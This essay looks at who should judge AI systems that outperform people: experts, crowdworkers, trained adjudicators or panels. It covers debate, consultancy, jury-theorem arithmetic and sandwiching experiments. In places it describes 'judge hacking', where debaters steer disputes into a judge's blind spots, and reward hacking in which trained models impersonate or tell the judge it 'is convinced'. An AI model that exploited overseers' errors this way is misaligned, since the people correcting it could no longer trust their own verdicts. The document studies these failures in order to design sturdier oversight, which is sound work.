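# Who Should Judge Superhuman AI: Experts, Crowdworkers, Trained Adjudicators or Panels

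## What a human overseer does, and the four candidates for the role

A human overseer, or judge, is a person whose verdict on an AI system's output helps to train, evaluate or approve the system. The role is easy to fill while people do the task better than the system. Once the system does it better, overseers have to judge work they could not have produced, and researchers call the methods for doing this reliably *scalable oversight*. Part of the problem is choosing the overseer, and the usual candidates are experts in the subject, laypeople hired online, people trained to judge, and panels of any of these.

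Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with software tools, to write a program that checks each new prescription against the drugs a patient already takes and warns of dangerous combinations. The agent returns six thousand lines of code, a one-page summary and a request to install the program on the hospital's computers. The pharmacist could not have written the code and cannot tell from reading it whether it will work. She can read the summary, try the program on thirty prescriptions whose answers she knows, and question the agent, but then she has to approve or refuse the installation. A programmer would understand the code better but might not notice that the warning for one particular pair of drugs was missing.

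### The jobs

The pharmacist is approving an action. An overseer may instead label outputs as good or bad so that the developer can train the model towards the good ones. Or they may score an evaluation, which doesn't change the model but informs a decision about whether to release it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, lists much the same uses for human ratings: training, evaluation and monitoring.

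The harm a mistake does depends on the job. If the pharmacist wrongly approves her program, one hospital has a faulty program. A wrong evaluation score misleads everyone who relies on it. A wrong training label does little harm alone, but if most overseers make the same mistake, the model learns it and repeats it for every user.

Approving actions is difficult in its own way because it goes on all day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users click through one request after another and stop attending to what they approve, while the agent's reasoning, plans and tool calls accumulate faster than anyone can read them. Auditors face a similar problem. According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, a person who audits AI agents for rare bad behaviour may see work that is nearly all fine, often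 in unfamiliar code.

Some outputs hardly need a judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task "crisp" if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, and "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, for example. Supervision is harder when human judgement is systematically flawed, as it is in deciding what a body of research implies about the safety of the next model. Judging the pharmacist's program involves both kinds of task, since checking whether it runs is crisp but deciding whether it gives the warnings a busy ward needs is fuzzy.

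On such tasks, a model trained to win approval will tend to keep only the errors its reviewers miss. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, warned of answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that are not obvious. They pointed out that this could happen without any intent to deceive, since a system trained on human verdicts might have no notion of truth apart from those verdicts.

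### How an output reaches the judge

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the judge typically sees two outputs for the same request and says which is better. Developers train a second model on many thousands of these choices to predict what a person would prefer, then train the original model to produce outputs that the second one rates highly. The judge gets no help, so our pharmacist would have to look at two programs and pick one unaided.

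In *consultancy*, one AI system argues for an answer the experimenter has assigned it, right or wrong, and the judge may question the system before deciding whether to accept its answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran every consultancy twice, once with the system arguing for the true statement and once for the false one. They treat consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, where the judge also hears only the model's side. In *open consultancy*, the system argues for whichever answer it would itself give, which is closer to how people use a chatbot.

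In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. In Irving and Askell's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, the first has no answer, and Bali wins. The judge could decide by following the exchange, without having thought of the passport problem. Proponents hope that when both sides play as well as possible, the arguments for true and useful answers win. Carro and colleagues limited each side to three turns of at most a hundred words.

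The last format is the *AI-written critique*. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reduces it to three steps: a model gives an answer, a second model points out flaws in it, and a judge reads both. Jain and colleagues class this as "rater assistance". A critic might tell the pharmacist that the program ignores drugs given by injection. She would still have to check whether this was true, because critics make mistakes too.

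### The four candidates

A *domain expert* is a person with professional knowledge of the subject of the task. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) makes the case for experts with the example of physicians, who can better tell when a system has misdiagnosed a disease if they have long experience of diagnosing it. But a task can have more than one subject, as the pharmacist's does. Irving and Askell mention medical malpractice, which takes detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. They add that some questions may need more specialities than any one person has, or deeper expertise than any human has. On a task where the AI is superhuman, even an expert is less capable than the AI, though the gap is smaller than for a layperson.

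A *crowdworker* is a layperson with little training for the work, whom a developer or researcher pays per task or per hour through an online platform. Jain and colleagues recruited theirs through Prolific, from a pool screened for general competence but not for fact-checking ability. In their first experiment, 475 people each worked for an hour or two and judged about 25 sentences an hour.

A *trained adjudicator* is a person selected or trained for skill at weighing evidence and argument on any subject. The closest existing occupations are court judge and professional fact-checker.

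A *panel* combines the verdicts of several judges by voting, averaging or discussion. Its members can be experts, crowdworkers, adjudicators or a mixture, so a claim that panels do better than experts means little unless the reader knows who sat on the panel.

The choice of candidate depends on three different qualifications, which people often confuse. Judging whether two drugs interact requires knowledge of the subject. Judging whether the agent's reply really answers an objection requires skill at weighing arguments, and a careful person who learned the relevant pharmacology that morning might do it well. How many false alarms the nurses should tolerate to catch one more dangerous combination is a question of values. The pharmacist's knowledge informs the answer, but it does not by itself give her the standing to decide for the nurses and patients it affects.

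Irving and Askell distinguish knowledge from skill at judging. They note that expertise often fails to carry over from one field to another, but the ability to evaluate an argument might. They are more cautious about values. They expect people to go on disagreeing about which actions are good even after unlimited time and information, and they point out that what is correct can depend on the community. In a trust game, for example, one player hands over money and hopes that the other will return a fair share. The right amount to return may differ between communities, and the way to learn it is to ask earlier players what one should return. Those players are qualified to answer because they belong to the community, and training in logic can't give an outsider that qualification.

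### Irving and Askell's questions

Language models in 2019 could not hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play the debaters while researchers studied the judge. They set out seven questions for social scientists. Two are about which kinds of question people answer better and whether rules for debaters would make debates easier to judge. The other five are about the judges.

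1. How skilled are people as judges by default? The test they had in mind is a person picked at random, without training, facing debaters who have learned either to help that person or to exploit his or her weaknesses.
2. Can we tell good judges from bad ones? One could compare a person's verdicts with those of other judges, of people who had more time, or of known experts. Ideally the filter would work without an independent source of truth, and it must not bias the choice of judges.
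3. Does skill at judging transfer across subjects? If it does not, a good record on old questions is no reason to trust a judge on the new ones that highly capable systems will raise.
4. Can training improve it? Their suggestions include practice, peer review, debiasing, tournaments and argument mapping, the drawing of an argument's structure as a diagram.
5. Do teams judge better than individuals, and should they vote or talk the matter through?

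This programme was modelled on research into forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had identified amateur "superforecasters" who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. Irving and Askell hoped that similar research might find, train or assemble "superjudges", people who could be trusted to reach the right answer in a well-played debate.

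The analogy with forecasters is attractive but has two weaknesses. First, events eventually show whether a forecaster was right, but nothing later confirms the verdicts that matter most in oversight. Irving and Askell saw this difficulty and proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges do not. Later *sandwiching* experiments, in which laypeople supervise a model that knows more than they do and experts score the result, follow the same plan. Second, unlike world events, an AI system in training adapts to its judge, so a superjudge would need both a good average record and few faults that an opponent could find.

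### Systematic human error

Irving later joined the UK AI Security Institute, whose work since 2025 has concentrated on those faults. The central distinction is between random and systematic error. Asking again, or asking more people, tends to cancel out random errors, but a judge who errs systematically gives the same wrong answer to the same kind of question every time.

In May 2025, UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* gave this a mathematical form. Earlier theory had the AI systems consult a human whose errors were at worst noise. The post assumes instead that the human is wrong on a small share of questions and that nobody knows which. If H(x) is the judge's answer to question x, and μ is the distribution from which the questions come, the assumption is

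Pr[H(x) is wrong] ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ,

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. Everything then turns on μ. A judge may be right on 99 per cent of the questions that people ordinarily meet, but debaters choose which questions their dispute comes down to, and well-trained debaters could steer dispute after dispute into the remaining one per cent. Voudouris, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk by the institute's cognitive scientist, describes this as steering towards the judge's blind spots, and proposes juries as a partial remedy. The exploitation of a judge's systematic errors by a trained AI now has a name, *judge hacking*.

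Irving's post suggests changing the rules of debate instead. The debater who attacks a claim may overwrite the judge's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions, and the claim stands only if its defence survives wherever the errors may be. One reader objected that ε seems impossible to check without correct answers to compare against. Someone replied that for some questions, a team with more expertise and time can supply better answers. That is reasonable, but it means judging everyone else against a panel of experts, who may make the same errors on a superhuman task.

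UK AISI's research agenda treats the same worry as a practical design problem. It assumes that the model knows more than its human raters, and that its outputs are in principle good or bad even if nobody can tell right away. UK AISI wants to know whether it helps to weight verdicts by the raters' confidence, pool several raters, let them talk first or give them more time. It also wants to know whether raters assisted by a weaker AI ignore it or follow it uncritically. Because the agenda assumes a knowable right answer, it does not address questions of standing.

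In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI: people's judgement is biased and shifts with context; they hold different values and dispute them; they have limited attention and throughput; they have trouble working out what would have happened otherwise; and they cannot easily verify what lies beyond their expertise. Hiring domain experts addresses the last of these most directly, but it reduces throughput. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, adds some detail on the first. People change their preference between two options when an irrelevant third appears, and they stop searching at the first answer that seems good enough. Nothing suggests that a professional qualification removes these habits.

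### The criteria of comparison

The candidates can be compared on five criteria. The first is *accuracy against ground truth*, the share of verdicts that match a correct answer known to the experimenters but not the judge. With two options, guessing scores 50 per cent.

*Resistance to persuasion* is a judge's ability to keep a right answer when given a good argument for a wrong one. It must be measured carefully, because a judge who never changes an answer would resist every falsehood but learn nothing. Carro and colleagues therefore ask their judges for an answer before and after the debate, arrange for about half to start with a correct belief about the topic, and count changes both toward and away from the right answer. *Deference*, accepting the model's answer because it came from the model, is the most common way for a judge to fail without being persuaded by an argument.

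*Calibration* is the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often the judge is right. For example, 80 per cent of the verdicts given with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. A well-calibrated judge of modest accuracy can still be useful, because the cases the judge is unsure about can go to someone else.

*Cost and speed* matter most for training labels. Irving and Askell could not rule out needing tens of millions of short human judgements. Ten million would take about 400,000 hours at the pace of Jain and colleagues' crowdworkers. If each judgement took 15 minutes with a debate transcript, ten million would take 2.5 million hours, more than most professions could supply.

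*Legitimacy* is the degree to which the people affected by a verdict have reason to accept the overseer's right to give it. It can't be checked against an answer key, and it can vary independently of the other qualities. A vote among the nurses may be the proper way to decide how many false alarms the pharmacist's program should raise, but it wouldn't show whether the code works.

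## What theory says about expertise and the number of judges

But if each nurse were right slightly more than half the time about whether the pharmacist's code works, their majority vote might be right more often than any one of them. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when this happens, and his *jury theorem* is still the basic argument for panels.

### The jury theorem

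Suppose an odd number of judges, n, answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability p, and they err independently, so that learning that one of them is wrong tells you nothing about the others. The majority is right whenever more than half the judges are, which happens with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of judges who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. For eleven judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that exactly six are right is 0.221, that exactly seven are right is 0.236, and so on up to eleven. These chances add up to 0.753, so the panel is right about 75 per cent of the time. A panel of seventeen such judges would do as well as one expert who is right 80 per cent of the time, and a panel of 101 would be right 98 per cent of the time.

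If judges err independently and each is right less than half the time, a majority vote becomes less accurate as the panel grows. When each judge is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 25 per cent of the time on a panel of 11 and about 2 per cent of the time on a panel of 101.

People who do better than chance on average, as most do, can still do worse than chance on particular questions. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges were right 72 per cent of the time about one short mystery story and 29 per cent about another, "The Missing Briefcase". If eleven people voted independently at those rates, the majority would be right 94 per cent of the time on the first story and 7 per cent on the second. The votes would look similar in both cases, with about seven in ten people on one side.

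### Shared errors

Judges can make the same mistakes without conferring, because a misleading story fools most of its readers. The *error correlation*, ρ, measures how much judges tend to be wrong on the same items. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together.

A correlated panel carries less information than its size suggests, and a short calculation shows how much less. If each judge errs with probability ε, the share of wrong votes on a panel of n varies from question to question with variance

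ε(1 − ε) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n,

a formula that *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, applies to machine panels. For m independent judges the variance would be ε(1 − ε)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the *effective number of judges*:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ. With ρ at 0.2, a panel of any size carries less information than five independent judges.

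Even a modest ρ can greatly reduce a panel's accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) models this by letting p vary from question to question, following a beta distribution whose spread depends on ρ. If p averages 60 per cent and ρ is one sixth, a majority of eleven judges is right 66 per cent of the time under this model, compared with 75 per cent if the judges were independent. Even an infinitely large panel would reach only 69 per cent, so no number of these judges could match the 80 per cent accuracy of the expert, which seventeen independent judges could. The paper also compares both formulas with the actual accuracy of juries that polled the same language model several times. The formula that assumes independence was off by a median of about 8 percentage points on one dataset and about 9 on another, while the corrected formula was off by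 less than 1 on both.

Human experts can make correlated errors too. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) asked fifteen people who had each run A/B tests for at least two years to predict the results of such tests. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and records which version does better. The experts judged fifty pairs of screenshots, and each side had won half the time. They agreed strongly with one another (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they were right 48.5 per cent of the time. Their majority was right on 24 of the 50 pairs, and even their most confident answers were right 49.3 per cent of the time.

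Dooskin puts ρ at 0.54. The effective number of judges is 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54), or about 1.8, and recruiting more experts of the same kind could never raise it to two. Fifteen people tossing coins independently would also have got about 25 of the 50 questions right, so the vote could have failed without the shared error that Dooskin blames. The correlation instead affects how often the experts agree. Independent guessers would split 12 to 3 or more lopsidedly on fewer than 4% of questions. Experts who have absorbed the same folk wisdom about web pages do so much more often, and an observer who saw only the votes would mistake their agreement for knowledge.

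The study is small, and it comes from Squoosh, a company that sells AI predictions of these same tests. The task may also be close to impossible from screenshots. Dooskin cites a survey in which more than 200 practitioners averaged 2.3 right out of 8. The study is therefore weak evidence about experts in general, but it does show why agreement doesn't prove that a panel is accurate. Judges can agree because they are right or because they learned the same mistake, and the only way to tell which is to test them on questions with known answers.

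### Judges of unequal skill

A simple majority gives the pharmacist and a passer-by one vote each. We can do better if the judges differ in skill and we know how skilled each one is.

Suppose both answers are equally likely at the outset. A judge who is right with probability p votes for answer A. This vote is p/(1 − p) times as likely if A is correct as it is if A is wrong, so it multiplies the odds on A by that amount. When the judges err independently, we multiply together the factors of everyone who voted for A and divide by the factors of everyone who voted against. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the best rule is then a weighted vote in which each judge has weight

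w = log(p / (1 − p)).

An expert who is right 80 per cent of the time multiplies the odds that their answer is right by 4, and a layperson who is right 60 per cent of the time multiplies the odds for theirs by 1.5. If three laypeople all disagree with the expert, their combined factor is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, so the expert's answer prevails, though with only a 54 per cent chance of being right. A fourth layperson who also disagrees raises the factor to about 5.1, and the laypeople's answer prevails. A judge who is right 50 per cent of the time gets a weight of zero, and a judge who is right less often gets a negative weight, because the opposite verdict is more likely to be right.

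Adding a few much weaker judges to a strong one therefore improves accuracy little. Adding one, two or three of these laypeople to the expert never changes a verdict, so it is a waste of money. Adding four changes it only when all four disagree with the expert, which raises accuracy from 80 per cent to 80.5.

Adding strong judges may not help either if they make the same mistakes. The best three-member panel in *SLMJury* scored 89.61 per cent, against 89.55 for its best single judge, because the top models were mostly wrong on the same items. The weights above would overcount such judges, since two experts who always agree should together get the weight of one.

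The other difficulty is estimating p. If the test questions with known answers are easier than the ones that matter, the expert's 80 per cent may overstate their accuracy on the harder questions.

### When training aims at the judge's approval

All these calculations assume that the questions do not depend on who is judging. Training an AI system on the judge's verdicts breaks that assumption.

Suppose one judge of computer programs errs at random in 10 per cent of verdicts. A second errs in only 1 per cent, but always approves a faulty program if it comes with a tidy report of passed tests. The first judge approves 90 per cent of good programs and 10 per cent of bad ones, so training still favours good programs. The second approves a bad program with a tidy report as reliably as a good program. If tidy reports are easier to produce than working code, training will tend to produce them, and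 the second judge will be worse to train on despite being more accurate on average. A judge's average accuracy therefore matters less than whether its errors are stable enough to learn and whether training can reach them.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a method, tested it with a judge program that identified handwritten digits from only six pixels of the image. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time. Then two players who could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels, three each, after searching for the moves most likely to convince the judge. Accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent. The judge's errors with random pixels were scattered across the digits, but the successful lies in the debates were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The players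 could reveal only pixels that lay on the digit, so an honest player could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. Adding copies of this judge would not have corrected these errors, because every copy would have accepted the same lies.

Language models also learn such tricks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes models trained on mathematics problems with another language model as judge. A model trained without an opponent started using impersonation and remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Training it against an opponent that could criticise the answer reduced this behaviour.

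### How able a judge must be

Whether an opposing debater helps depends partly on the judge. Irving and colleagues worried about a debater who opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, because the honest debater's sound reply may rest on premises the judge does not accept. Psychologists call the underlying habit of rating an argument by whether one believes its conclusion, and neglecting its logic, *belief bias*. From their mathematical model of debate, Irving and colleagues inferred that above some threshold of judging ability, only the ability of the AI systems limits what debate can achieve. They did not know whether people are above that threshold. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* developed the idea into a research programme, whose opening question about untrained judges is in effect whether they are above the threshold.

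Condorcet's formula gives a rough picture of why there might be a threshold. Suppose a debate consists of eleven independent exchanges, and the judge sides with whoever wins more of them. If the judge favours the honest debater in each exchange 60 per cent of the time, that debater wins about 75 per cent of debates. If the judge is so easily misled that the figure is 40 per cent, the honest debater wins only about 25 per cent, and the judge would do better to decide after one exchange. In this model, adding exchanges magnifies whatever tendency the judge already has. Real exchanges are not independent, however, and one decisive fact can outweigh ten poor replies.

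Experiments with machine judges give mixed evidence on whether weak judges fall below the threshold. Carro and colleagues found that Gemma-3-4B, a small language model, was right 72.3 per cent of the time before reading debates and 47.5 per cent afterwards. But in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a deliberately weakened judge gained more from extra rounds than a stronger one did. When also given a rebuttal to the criticism, it was nearly as accurate as the stronger judge given only the answer and the criticism. So weakness alone does not put a judge below the threshold. A judge who cannot solve the problem may still be able to follow a good rebuttal, but one who can't follow it must rely on how confident the debaters seem.

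If people fall below the threshold, Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies besides a majority vote. One is to give more weight to better judges, and they cite a study in which tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted belief bias. Another is to change the instructions, since asking people what they know instead of what they believe has raised scores on science tests. Training judges or setting aside the questions that people judge badly might also help. None of these remedies requires judges to know the subject, so the threshold idea gives some support to trained adjudicators. Knowledge can still help, because a judge with more of it shares more premises with an honest debater.

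### How little a judge may need to inspect

Debate can also reduce how much a judge needs to know. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater says that a particular lemma is false, the other defends it, and they narrow the dispute to a single inference. Both might accept that A is the left adjoint of B, that B is unique and that left adjoints are unique, and disagree only about whether A is therefore unique. A person with some mathematical training can check that step without knowing what a left adjoint is.

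Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much of a debate the judge has to read. Their main device is *cross-examination*. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a computation. The other, Bob, either accepts the result or points to one step that does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has s steps, then the judge reads at most

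log₂(s) + 3 bits.

The logarithm is the length of Bob's pointer, and the other three bits are the values Alice claimed for the step and its two inputs. For a computation of about a million steps, the total is 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, for any problem a debate of manageable length can settle, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

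In the hospital, Bob might name one pair of drugs for which the new program gives no warning. The pharmacist could check that pair without reading any code. If he pointed to a faulty line of code instead, she would need a programmer. The right expert therefore depends on where the dispute ends, which nobody may know in advance.

The theorem counts bits, not time, and a judge may need an hour to understand what 23 bits refer to. It also assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who never errs. The second assumption is more troubling here because the verdict depends on a single check. A judge who misjudges one step in 100,000 would get about ten wrong in a computation of a million steps. A dishonest Alice could put her error in one of those ten, or a dishonest Bob could challenge one that is correct.

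### Juries against judge hacking

Voudouris, Witte and Akata discuss this danger in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). A recursive debate repeatedly splits a claim into smaller ones until the judge can decide one directly. Carro and colleagues summarise the paper as making a theoretical case for juries, especially diverse ones.

Diversity would matter because it makes judges less likely to be wrong together. If five judges each misjudge 1 per cent of questions and their blind spots are unrelated, at least three of them are wrong together on about one question in 100,000. If their blind spots are the same, the jury is wrong on one question in 100, as a single judge would be, and adding members changes nothing. Voudouris, Witte and Akata predict the same for juries with a shared bias.

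These numbers overstate the protection that even the diverse jury offers, because a debater who can search long enough needs only one question on which three members fail. This is why Voudouris, Witte and Akata regard performance against the worst claims a debater can reach as crucial. Choosing a jury for diversity makes such claims rarer and presumably harder to find, but does not eliminate them.

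They leave open several design questions, including how diverse a jury should be and whether some of its members should be AI systems. Carro and colleagues offer preliminary answers, including one on shared bias. When all the AI judges on a panel were copies of one model, increasing the panel from three members to seven did not reliably improve its performance. When the members were different models with different personas, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The design can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas. It also doesn't test the worst case, because the debaters defended assigned statements and did not search for the judges' weaknesses.

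The theory implies that adding another expert from the same school may improve a panel less than adding a somewhat weaker judge who makes different mistakes. The weaker judge must still do better than chance on the disputed questions, which is hard to guarantee when a debater chooses those questions.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

All these ways of combining verdicts assume that each judge can give one. On a task that spans several fields, an expert may be able to say only that the answer lies outside their own. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give the example of a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient but is sure that the disease is not cardiovascular. They show that, with enough of these exclusions, it is possible to measure an AI system's accuracy even if nobody knows the right answers.

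Suppose every question has K options, one of them correct, and an expert excludes one wrong option. Let A be the model's accuracy, and let q be how often the excluded option turns out to be the model's answer. When the model is right, this never happens. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the expert has excluded one of the same K − 1. If the expert's exclusion is equally likely to be any of them, the two coincide with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore

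q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), and so A = 1 − (K − 1)q.

Yin and colleagues write the same estimate in terms of how often the model avoids the excluded option.

Suppose 400 patients each have four possible diagnoses, one each from cardiology, oncology, neurology and infectious disease. For each patient, the hospital picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the diagnosis in that specialist's field is correct. The specialists will say yes about 100 times, which gives a right answer to score the model against, and will rule the diagnosis out the other 300 times. If the model gave the excluded diagnosis in 30 of those 300 cases, then q, the share of such cases, is 0.1, and the model's estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. Counting only how often the model avoided the excluded diagnosis would give 90 per cent instead.

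The estimate depends on the *uniformity assumption*, that each wrong option is equally likely to be excluded. This holds if the specialist is picked at random, but not if specialists choose which option to exclude, because they would tend to exclude absurd options, which a capable model seldom picks. If the excluded option matched the model's wrong answers half as often as it should, q would be 0.05 and the estimate would rise to 85 per cent, even though the model was no more accurate.

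An exclusion also gives less information than a right answer. To match the precision of n right answers, the hospital needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) exclusions. With four options and a model that is 70 per cent accurate, that is almost four times as many. The 300 exclusions give an estimate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and combining them with the 100 confirmed diagnoses reduces it to about 3.4.

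Specialists can still be wrong. If a cardiologist and the model both mistake a lung condition for heart disease, the cardiologist confirms the model's error and the hospital records it as a success. Such errors would matter more if a developer trained on the estimate. Yin and colleagues did something similar when they used the estimate in place of true accuracy to select among automatically designed AI agents, and they found that the agents improved.

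The method suits evaluation, where the aim is a score over many questions with a fixed list of answers, but a cardiologist cannot use it to check whether the model is right about a particular patient.

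## Sandwiching experiments: laypeople supervising a model that knows more

Specialists who can at least rule answers out are not always available. Sandwiching experiments test this harder case, in which the overseers know less than the model about every part of the task.

### Cotra's proposal

The idea comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), a blog post she wrote while at the funder Open Philanthropy. Her example was GPT-3, a language model of the time, which had absorbed more about illnesses and remedies than the typical Reddit user but tended to imitate a random person on the internet when asked for health advice. Cotra wanted to know how people who understand less medicine than the model could get its best advice and tell that they had succeeded. She called such models narrowly superhuman, meaning better than some people at some task. She was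 not interested in game-playing programs, even those that beat everyone, because the result of a game shows how well the program played without anyone having to judge it.

A sandwiching experiment puts the model between two groups of people.

1. The researchers pick a fuzzy task on which the model could outperform one group but not the other.
2. The more capable group, the experts, train a copy of the model with their own demonstrations and feedback. This copy sets the standard.
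3. The non-experts try to get equally good work out of the model. They may use any tool they like, including the model itself, but nothing that comes from the experts.
4. When the non-experts believe they have succeeded, the experts return and compare the results. If the non-experts were mistaken, the researchers revise the method and run the experiment again.

In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot program try to get results from a coding model as good as those software engineers got. In another, people who speak only one of the two languages supervise a translation model. She expected these supervisors to need some combination of AI assistants, simpler explanations from the model and ways to split a problem among many people. She also listed training the workers and separating their good judgements from their mistakes, which bear most directly on who should judge.

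One commenter insisted that the experts be "completely and totally absent from the training process", and Cotra agreed that she should have stressed this. The non-experts represent all of us at a time when nobody knows more than the model, so a method that relied on expert data would fail then. In the hospital example, the pharmacist would have to get the agent to write a sound program without expert help, and a team of programmers and pharmacologists would inspect it only after she had declared it ready.

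The same commenter doubted that the non-experts would do well, because businesses have been running a similar experiment for centuries. An owner knows what she wants from a contract but doesn't know the law, so she hires a lawyer, who has the opposite problem. The commenter guessed that an owner with legal training would usually end up with a much better contract than an owner without it working with a lawyer.

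### The first test

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first experiment of this kind at the AI company Anthropic. In their much simpler version of the design, participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which no real overseer would.

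The study recruited ten participants through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and paid them at least $20 an hour. Five of them answered exam questions from MMLU, which covers subjects from school level to professional qualifications. The other five answered questions from QuALITY about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. They had five minutes, though reading such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes. Every question had four options. Each person answered 100 questions with the help of a chat assistant and then a different 100 without it.

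| Percentage of answers correct | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| People alone, vote of four | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model, average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, vote of four | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

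Votes from more confident voters counted for more. The model did best when it reasoned through each question twenty times and a second model picked the most promising attempt. The expert figure for exam questions is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score, and the expert figure for reading comes from people with no time limit.

People working with the model were about ten points more accurate than the model's best method, and 18 to 28 points more accurate than people alone. They developed sensible ways of questioning the model. Several asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't sway them. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation in between, to see whether the model's answers contradicted each other. On the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up.

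But on the exam questions, their confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent on average, while their accuracy rose only from 57 to 75. With the model's help, the vote of four reached the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, on 84 of the 100 exam questions. About 16 of those 84 answers were wrong, so even a panel's near-certainty was a poor guide to which answers needed checking.

The table leaves out two of the ten participants. Without help, one scored 84 per cent on the exam questions and the other scored 89 per cent on the timed reading, so both did better than the average person did with the model. Bowman and colleagues had good reason to drop them, since the design requires people who know less than the model. They could not entirely rule out cheating, but thought these two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. Anyone looking for overseers would want to know more about such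 people, although their advantage seems to have been knowledge and reading speed, not skill at weighing arguments.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

People can outscore a model without supervising it. If they answer the questions they know and copy the model's answers to the rest, they will score higher than either they or the model would alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspected that this had happened on the exam questions and went back to Bowman's transcripts to check.

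Participants did worse on exam questions when they had longer conversations with the model, which suggests that careful questioning did not produce the gains. Those who got a question right had sent 4.5 messages on average, and those who got it wrong had sent 5.6. Participants who sent no messages did best. The pattern was stronger in a repeat of the experiment with a better model, where the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On the reading questions, the length of the conversation made no difference.

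A rough calculation shows how far this simple strategy could go. Suppose a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. With four options, their accuracy alone is

k + (1 − k)/4.

This equals 57.2 per cent, the score of people alone, when k is about 0.43. Now suppose that instead of guessing, the person copies a model that is right 57.2 per cent of the time. Their accuracy becomes

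0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756,

or 75.6 per cent. Bowman's participants scored 75.4. So close a match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people always know what they know, and that the model does as well on the questions they find hard as on the ones they find easy. Still, it means that the whole gain could have arisen without anyone catching the model in a mistake.

The transcripts do not prove that it did, because people presumably talk longer about harder questions, and that alone would link long conversations to wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy may explain some of the gain. The reading results are better evidence of real checking, since nobody knew the stories beforehand, but those participants had the text and could compare the model's claims with it.

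The distinction matters because, as models improve, overseers gain less from answering the questions they know themselves. Once the model knows everything its overseer knows, this strategy is equivalent to deferring to the model.

### Questions that participants could not answer alone

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment on topics that participants would know little about. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model, GPT-3.5, had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew that the model was usually right, but not on which questions. They gave a first answer, discussed the question with the model without using the web, and answered again. Half also read two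 short arguments by the model beforehand, one for each option.

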